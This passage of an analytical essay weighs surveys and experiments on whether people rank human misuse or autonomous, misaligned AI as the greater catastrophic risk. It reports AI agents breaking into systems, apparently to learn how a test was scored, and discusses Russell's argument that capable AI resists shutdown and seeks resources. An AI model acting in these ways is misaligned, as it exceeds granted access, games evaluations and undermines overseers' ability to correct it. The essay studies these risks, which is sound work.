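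| Risk | Carrying on as now (%) | With precautions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Misalignment | about 17 | 9 |

The weapons and cyberattacks category, which covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon, is about 4 points ahead of misalignment in the first column. But its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 27.5, so the experts may have seen no real difference between the two.

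The risk with the highest figure is "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, such as an AI deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself to other computers. A model that can design a virus is dangerous whether terrorists use it or people lose control of it. Experts who worry mainly about what AI can do may see little point in asking who will be to blame.

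When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Misalignment was not among the top five, so at most 21.6 per cent picked it. The experts' concerns were widely spread, as even the most common choice got only a little over twice the 12.5 per cent (3 / 24) that each risk would have got if they had chosen at random.

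The definition of catastrophe may favour misuse, because a cyberattack on banks that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would count as much as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, and imagined different ways it could happen.

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, in which Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The repository records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk. These labels are useful for finding risks of one kind, but counting them would be a poor way to compare the two dangers. If ten reports describe rogue AI in slightly different words, it gets ten entries, however likely it is.

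The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, instead separates malicious use from malfunctions, and counts loss of control as a malfunction alongside ordinary reliability failures. A chatbot that invents a legal case and an AI system that escapes its makers therefore fall into the same category, although the first is a mistake and the second might be competently pursuing the wrong goal. The division has a practical advantage over "people or AI", because the chlorine leak caused by a frozen sensor fits under malfunctions.

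### Arguments for putting misuse first

Misuse doesn't require AI to behave in any new way. Some people already want to kill at random or bring down a state, but many of them lack the skill. *AI Risk*, by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation that also warns about rogue AI, argues that AI will increase the number of people able to make biological agents, and so raise the danger of an engineered pandemic. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers redirected an AI system built for medical research, and the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in a few hours.

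The numbers matter because one attacker is enough. Suppose that 1,000 people could make a deadly virus and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing one in a given year. The chance that somebody does so is then

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1 per cent.

If AI raises the number of capable people to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the chance becomes 63 per cent.

Someone with a list of 40,000 molecules still needs materials, equipment and practice to make a weapon, which weakens the case for worrying about misuse. AI could also help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design. The case is stronger for less deadly attacks, since Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI. One expert in the Delphi study expected cyberattacks to be "a permanent fixture of AI related risks".

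Aligning AI would not remove the danger of misuse, because a perfectly obedient system is a better weapon than one that sometimes ignores its orders. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* considers a scenario in which somebody uses a properly aligned AI system to wage a war destructive enough to cause extinction.

### Arguments for putting misalignment first

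The argument that AI Impacts showed its respondents comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that because it is hard to write down everything people value, an AI system's objective will cover only some of what matters, and a system that pursues it hard will often push the rest to extremes. For example, an AI system that runs a city's transport with the sole aim of preventing road deaths could prevent them all by closing every road. Nobody wanted this, but the objective did not mention that people need to travel.

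People could normally correct such a mistake. But Russell then argues that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it complete almost any task. If it succeeds, the mistake becomes permanent. The argument doesn't require a terrorist or dictator, so it applies even to a well-meaning company with honest customers.

Some researchers think humans could soon lose control of AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The following month, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everybody dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Irving's estimate covers deaths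 from misuse as well as misalignment, so someone could share it while expecting the cause to be a war fought with such systems.

Machine-learning authors seem to find Russell's first step more convincing than his second. In the 2023 survey, 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Of the 11 traits in the survey, taking actions to gain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. That isn't reassuring in itself, since a single power-seeking system might be enough to cause a disaster.

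*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI (2023)*, which treats loss of control separately from misuse, found the evidence for misaligned systems that seek power concerning but inconclusive. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored. The break-in fits the idea of misalignment well, because the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had wanted. It is much weaker evidence of power-seeking, since OpenAI was able to contain them.

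### Whether a bigger disaster changes the order

An expert can consistently think that misuse is the more likely cause of a million deaths and loss of control the more likely cause of extinction. The chance of extinction by either route is

chance of a mass disaster × chance that it then kills everybody.

Suppose an expert gives misuse a 20 per cent chance of causing a mass disaster and loss of control a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that one in a hundred misuse disasters would kill everybody, compared with one in ten loss-of-control disasters. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 per cent from misuse and 0.5 per cent from loss of control. Loss of control is therefore two and a half times as likely to cause extinction, even though misuse is four times as likely to cause a mass disaster.

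With the Delphi study's estimates, a much smaller difference would do. Weapons and cyberattacks had a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment about 17, so misalignment would come out ahead at extinction if its catastrophes were only

21 / 17 ≈ 1.24

times as likely to kill everybody. There are reasons to expect at least that. Most human attackers want somebody to survive, if only themselves, and they can run out of money, change their minds or be caught. An AI system that people can't shut down might keep going. On the other hand, a virus or a nuclear war can also get out of its makers' hands, so an attacker needn't intend extinction to cause it.

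The surveys are consistent with researchers giving misalignment more weight when the disaster is larger, but they don't establish it. Machine-learning authors were more concerned about dangerous groups than about AI with the wrong goals, yet they gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general. The first question measured concern and the second measured probability, so the size of the disaster may not explain the difference. The specialists whom Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed considered an existential catastrophe, but they gave misuse and war about as much weight as any single misalignment scenario. Neither the 120 experts in the American comparison nor the 119 in the German one had to say which danger was more likely to cause extinction.

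A panel could test the shift by forecasting disasters of different sizes and splitting each forecast into intended and unintended disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that did the first part in May and June 2026, when it forecast both large and smaller AI-caused harms.

The evidence that misuse loses its lead as disasters grow more severe is weaker still for the public. The American voters surveyed in 2023 rated misuse as more likely than the existential scenarios, but not as higher in impact. This is consistent with such a shift, but the voters never said who would cause human extinction. In Bryson Gillette's poll, concentrated power and loss of control ranked about equally as objections to both expert-level and superhuman AI. So public opinion did not move towards loss of control as the imagined AI grew more capable, though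 a more capable AI is not the same as a deadlier disaster.

No known survey of the public has varied the number of deaths while keeping the possible culprits the same. A pollster could adapt Quinnipiac's question by asking half the sample about a disaster that kills a thousand people and the other half about one that kills everybody. With 600 people in each half, and about 60 per cent of those with an opinion choosing humans, the margin of error for the difference would be a little under 6 points. If the public reasoned like the expert in the example above, the share who blame humans would be lower in the second half by far more than that.

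## Why people point to people, and whether they are right to

People may rank misuse first because they think of AI as a tool, because they have encountered scams and deepfakes, because they find intended harm worse, or because they distrust whoever controls AI. Experiments on blame and on disasters lend some support to the explanation about intended harm. The other three are largely conjecture, since no known survey has checked whether people with these beliefs or experiences are the ones who rank misuse first.

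### AI as a tool

Someone who thinks AI only follows orders will look for the danger in whoever gives them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant University of Wisconsin survey, conducted in October 2025 with a nationally representative online sample of 2,519 American adults. The table shows how many at least somewhat agreed or disagreed with eight statements about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or music.

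| Generative AI systems … | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| are capable of producing reliable content | 48.8 | 26.0 |
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| are designed to operate with the public's best interest | 28.9 | 41.6 |
| can distinguish what is true and false | 25.6 | 48.4 |
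| are transparent about how they produce content | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3 | 52.8 |
| can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20.2 | 55.6 |

More people agreed than disagreed that AI can only do what humans tell it to do, but those who agreed were not a majority. The researchers had just described generative AI to respondents as "a tool", which may have led more of them to agree.

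The low share of respondents who agreed that AI decides rightly without supervision doesn't show that people consider AI a mere tool. Some may disagree because they expect an unsupervised AI system to decide badly, which is a reason to fear autonomous AI. Nearly two-thirds of respondents also wanted to hold AI responsible for its decisions, which would be odd if they considered it a mere tool.

Eom and colleagues didn't ask whether people feared misuse or autonomous AI more, and they report no breakdown of perceived risk by these beliefs, so the tool explanation remains untested. It probably can't explain the whole result, either. If the Wisconsin figures had held among Quinnipiac's respondents, and everyone who thought AI only follows orders had chosen humans, those people would have made up 41.5 of the 52 per cent who chose humans. At least 10 per cent of the sample would have chosen humans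 without holding that belief.

There is better evidence that seeing AI as autonomous makes it more frightening. In four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous made people see AI in general as more of a threat. People who doubt that AI can act by itself may therefore fear it less, but the experiments don't show that they fear misuse more than other people do.

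### Scams that people have met

Many people have had a fraudulent call or seen a fake video, but almost nobody has encountered an AI system that escaped its makers. People who use the availability heuristic, judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, would therefore rate misuse higher than autonomous AI. *How do people judge risks* (2012) treats this as one of two main accounts of how laypeople judge risks, along with the affect heuristic, in which people go by how a danger makes them feel. The affect heuristic could instead lead people to rate autonomous AI higher, because a film about killer robots can frighten someone who has never encountered one.

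The dangers that worry Americans most tend to be familiar. Of the eight concerns in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), the greatest was the use of fake photos and audio to manipulate an election. Almost 40 per cent were extremely concerned about this, and another 18 per cent were very concerned. Just over half were very or extremely concerned about AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information, compared with 32 per cent for robots that provide health care. But familiarity may not be the reason for the difference, because manipulating an election is wrong in itself and providing health care is not.

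It would be more informative to compare people who have been targeted by an AI scam with people who have not. No known survey has reported whether those targeted are more likely to rank misuse above autonomous AI.

Studies of familiarity with the technology itself give little support to the explanation. In an online experiment with 1,800 people, *Between AI fear and digital agency* found that those who used social media more or were more comfortable with technology saw less risk in generative AI, including less risk of misinformation, while unfamiliarity increased fear. However, someone can use chatbots every day without ever having been the victim of a deepfake.

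Travis M. found almost no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and their average concern across the 16 dangers on Clearer Thinking's list. The rank correlation was −0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.1 for the 403 respondents. Self-reported knowledge also had no notable correlation with concern about scams or superintelligence. Spirituality was the only personal trait in the survey that had a notable correlation with concern about superintelligence, and that correlation was weak, at 0.20. Only 11 respondents claimed either to know nothing about AI or to be experts, so the survey could have missed differences at the extremes.

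People may also give more weight to present harms than to future ones, whoever is to blame. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats. Concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings, and people worried more about job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Job losses and discrimination can happen without anyone intending them, so these results suggest that autonomous AI may rank low because people see it as a future danger, not because it lacks a human culprit.

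### Harm that somebody intends

People judge the same damage more harshly when humans cause it than when nature does. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found this in experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*. In one scenario, described in slides by Siegrist (2018), oil kills more than 1,200 birds. Participants considered the deaths worse when the oil leaked from a platform than when it seeped naturally through cracks in the sea bed.

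This fits the idea that a human culprit makes a danger more worrying, but it doesn't test the effect of malice, because nothing in the story suggests that anybody spilled the oil on purpose. People build AI systems, just as they build oil platforms, so respondents may blame humans as much for harm by autonomous AI as for an oil leak. The experiment would then give no reason to expect misuse to rank higher than autonomous AI.

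Experiments on blame come closer to the comparison that polls make. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts and rate the blame of the system and its user separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself, they gave the AI 74 and the user 50. The ratings were almost the same when the AI also set its own goal, after working out that money would increase its influence over society.

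So people are willing to blame an AI system when it chooses the harmful means. This makes it less likely that Quinnipiac's respondents chose humans only because they couldn't think of an AI as a culprit.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. The table compares a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
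|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks accounts on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack accounts when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The human gets at least 20 points more blame in every row. About 55 people rated each original version and 80 each swapped one. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for each difference would be

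1.96 × 30 × √(1/55 + 1/80) ≈ 10 points,

so chance can't easily explain the pattern. A preference for blaming people could push some respondents towards "humans" in a poll. But blame concerns something that has already happened, whereas worry concerns what might happen. A man may think that a burglar deserves far more blame than a faulty boiler and still be more afraid of the boiler.

People also differ in whether they think a machine can be blamed at all. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of harm caused by algorithms, this belief was the most important factor in how much people blamed an AI system. Those who thought it possible to blame a machine blamed the system about as much as they blamed its designer and user.

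Far fewer people blame an AI system when they must divide a fixed amount of fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases and split 100 per cent of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Only 36 per cent gave the AI any fault in either of their two cases. Even when an AI system had deleted a business's data, participants assigned it no fault in 63 per cent of answers.

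That seems to contradict the hacking experiment, but the jurors had first learned legal tests of fault, such as whether somebody had failed to take reasonable care. Dividing 100 per cent also resembles a forced choice, whereas the hacking experiment used separate ratings.

None of these experiments tested whether people worry more about a disaster that somebody intends than about an equally bad one caused by AI that nobody told to do harm.

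### Distrust of companies and governments

A person who dislikes technology companies may answer "humans" because the word brings those companies to mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If 60 per cent of these people had chosen humans, and only 29 per cent of everyone else, the total would have been

0.74 × 60 + 0.26 × 29 ≈ 52 per cent,

which is what Quinnipiac found. But the total would also be 52 per cent if both groups had chosen humans equally often. No known poll reports the two groups separately, so the figures for distrust and for fear of misuse can't show that one causes the other.

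The closest evidence on distrust comes from a survey about regulating AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. After controlling for other characteristics, the researchers found that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a clear difference to that support. Distrust could still affect whether people fear human misuse or autonomous AI more, but it could push them towards either.

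### Is the public mistaken?

Those who think the public is right to put misuse first can point out that criminals have already used AI to clone voices and make child sexual abuse material, neither of which required a system with goals of its own. Experts also tend to put people's uses of AI first. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts for their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent).

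One view is that fear of an AI takeover comes mostly from films, exaggerated news and ignorance. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue that lack of education about AI is one of the greatest causes of this fear. They cite forecasts in which superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction, while AI experts gave it 3 per cent. They conclude that the threat of a complete AI takeover is low.

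Even 3 per cent is a great deal when the outcome is extinction. Ignorance is also a doubtful explanation. Giving people longer descriptions of the dangers did not clearly change their concern in Travis M.'s survey, and in Bryson Gillette's poll, the Americans who knew more about AI were more likely to see uncontrollable AI as a good reason not to build superhuman systems. (The German comparison supports Hilliard and colleagues better, since the AI experts there were less inclined than the public to expect a loss of control.)

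A misuse disaster needs fewer assumptions than an autonomous one, but that doesn't always make it more likely. For a misuse disaster, somebody must want to cause one and have an AI system that can help. For an autonomous disaster, a system must be capable of causing one, pursue a goal that leads to it, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. If each of three conditions has a 70 per cent chance of being met, given the ones before, the chance of meeting all three is about 34 per cent (0.7³). With two conditions at 50 per cent each, it is only 25 per cent. The worst kinds of misuse also have more than two conditions, because a terrorist needs materials and practice as well.

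People who think the public underrates autonomous AI reply that it, too, has now done harm. Nguyen and colleagues list the 2026 break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside deepfake scams as examples of documented harms and risks. Defenders of the public's ranking can point out that the break-ins fell far short of a catastrophe, but so did the scams. The long record of fraud shows that misuse is common, but it is weak evidence of how likely misuse is to cause a disaster, because nobody has yet used AI to kill millions of people.

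The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that capable agents have been in use for three years without one. An annual chance p would have produced three such years with a probability of (1 − p)³. For that to fall to 5 per cent, p would have to be

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63 per cent.

Three years without a disaster therefore rule out only a very high annual risk. This supports the argument that an unfamiliar danger isn't necessarily small, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. Anyone who ranks autonomous AI first still needs a reason to think that such systems will pursue harmful goals and succeed.

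A third view is that the choice between blaming people and blaming AI is a false one, because people build and release the systems that go wrong. The public may overlook the developers' role. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, researchers showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a chatbot failed. Many participants knew about failures that a user can see, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices, such as how they collect and use data.

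People consider the developer when a story mentions one. In another version of their hacking experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a company that had either ignored its security test results or never run the tests. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the theft in both cases. Adding it made them blame the user less but barely changed how they judged the AI.

But most people don't simply transfer an AI system's fault to the company. Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and had them divide the blame again. One juror had first given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, and then gave 25 to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell even though its AI no longer carried any blame. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went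 to the user or the victim. Part of this is arithmetic, because dividing the AI's share in proportion to the remaining shares also gives some of it to the user and the victim. If only increases larger than these proportional ones count, the figure is 27 per cent.

The law could hold companies responsible whatever jurors think. Nguyen and colleagues explain that courts could treat an AI system like an employee, whose employer is liable for harm the employee causes at work, or like a defective product. From 9 December 2026 the European Union applies strict liability to AI products, so a victim doesn't have to prove the maker was careless.

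The third view is persuasive about who should pay for the damage, but the two dangers still differ. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist from getting help with a virus, but it won't stop an agent from breaking out of a test. A company can also test a system carefully and still release it with a flawed goal that no known test would have found.

The evidence, then, supports people who rank misuse above autonomous AI as a source of fraud and other everyday crime. The record can't establish which is the greater threat for catastrophes, and polls that measure only concern can't show that the public is wrong.

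### Does the feared culprit decide the policy?

People who fear misuse would presumably want checks on customers, tougher policing and limits on who can get powerful models, while those who fear autonomous AI would want slower development and systems that people can always shut down. This is an assumption, because no known survey has published support for such measures separately for the two groups.

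Quinnipiac's published totals do allow a partial answer. Seventy-seven per cent of its respondents wanted a slowdown or a temporary stop, which leaves 23 per cent who didn't. Even if all of those 23 had been among the 52 per cent who chose human misuse, the share of that group in favour of slowing or stopping would have been

(52 − 23) / 52 ≈ 56 per cent.

So most people who put misuse first also wanted slower development, a measure one might expect those who fear AI itself to favour. By the same reasoning, since 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards, at least 73 per cent of those who chose humans and at least 58 per cent of those who chose autonomous agents did too. The real shares are probably higher, but the totals don't show which group supported the standards more.

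Two sets of experiments also count against a neat division between misuse and autonomous AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, which goes far beyond punishing the people responsible. Among those who didn't read about them, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a ban. By contrast, when Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, people felt more threatened but were no more in favour of regulating AI.

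Lundgren and Tallberg compared people by how they saw AI's risks, but not by whom they feared. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals for governing AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, thought its effects on society were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Someone who worries about unpredictable effects might fear either runaway systems or new criminal uses of AI.

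The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, but other preferences varied more. People favoured government over company control in policing and warfare but not in the workplace, and they supported international rules most strongly for warfare. The setting in which people imagine the harm may therefore affect which institutions they want in charge.

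Quinnipiac could test the assumed link without another poll, because it asked the same people which danger concerned them more and what they wanted done. About 625 of them chose humans and 397 autonomous agents. The margin of error for a difference between these groups would be at most

1.96 × √(0.25/625 + 0.25/397) ≈ 6.3 points,

or nearly 8 after allowing for weighting. That would be precise enough to reveal whether the two groups want substantially different policies, though not to detect a difference of a few points.
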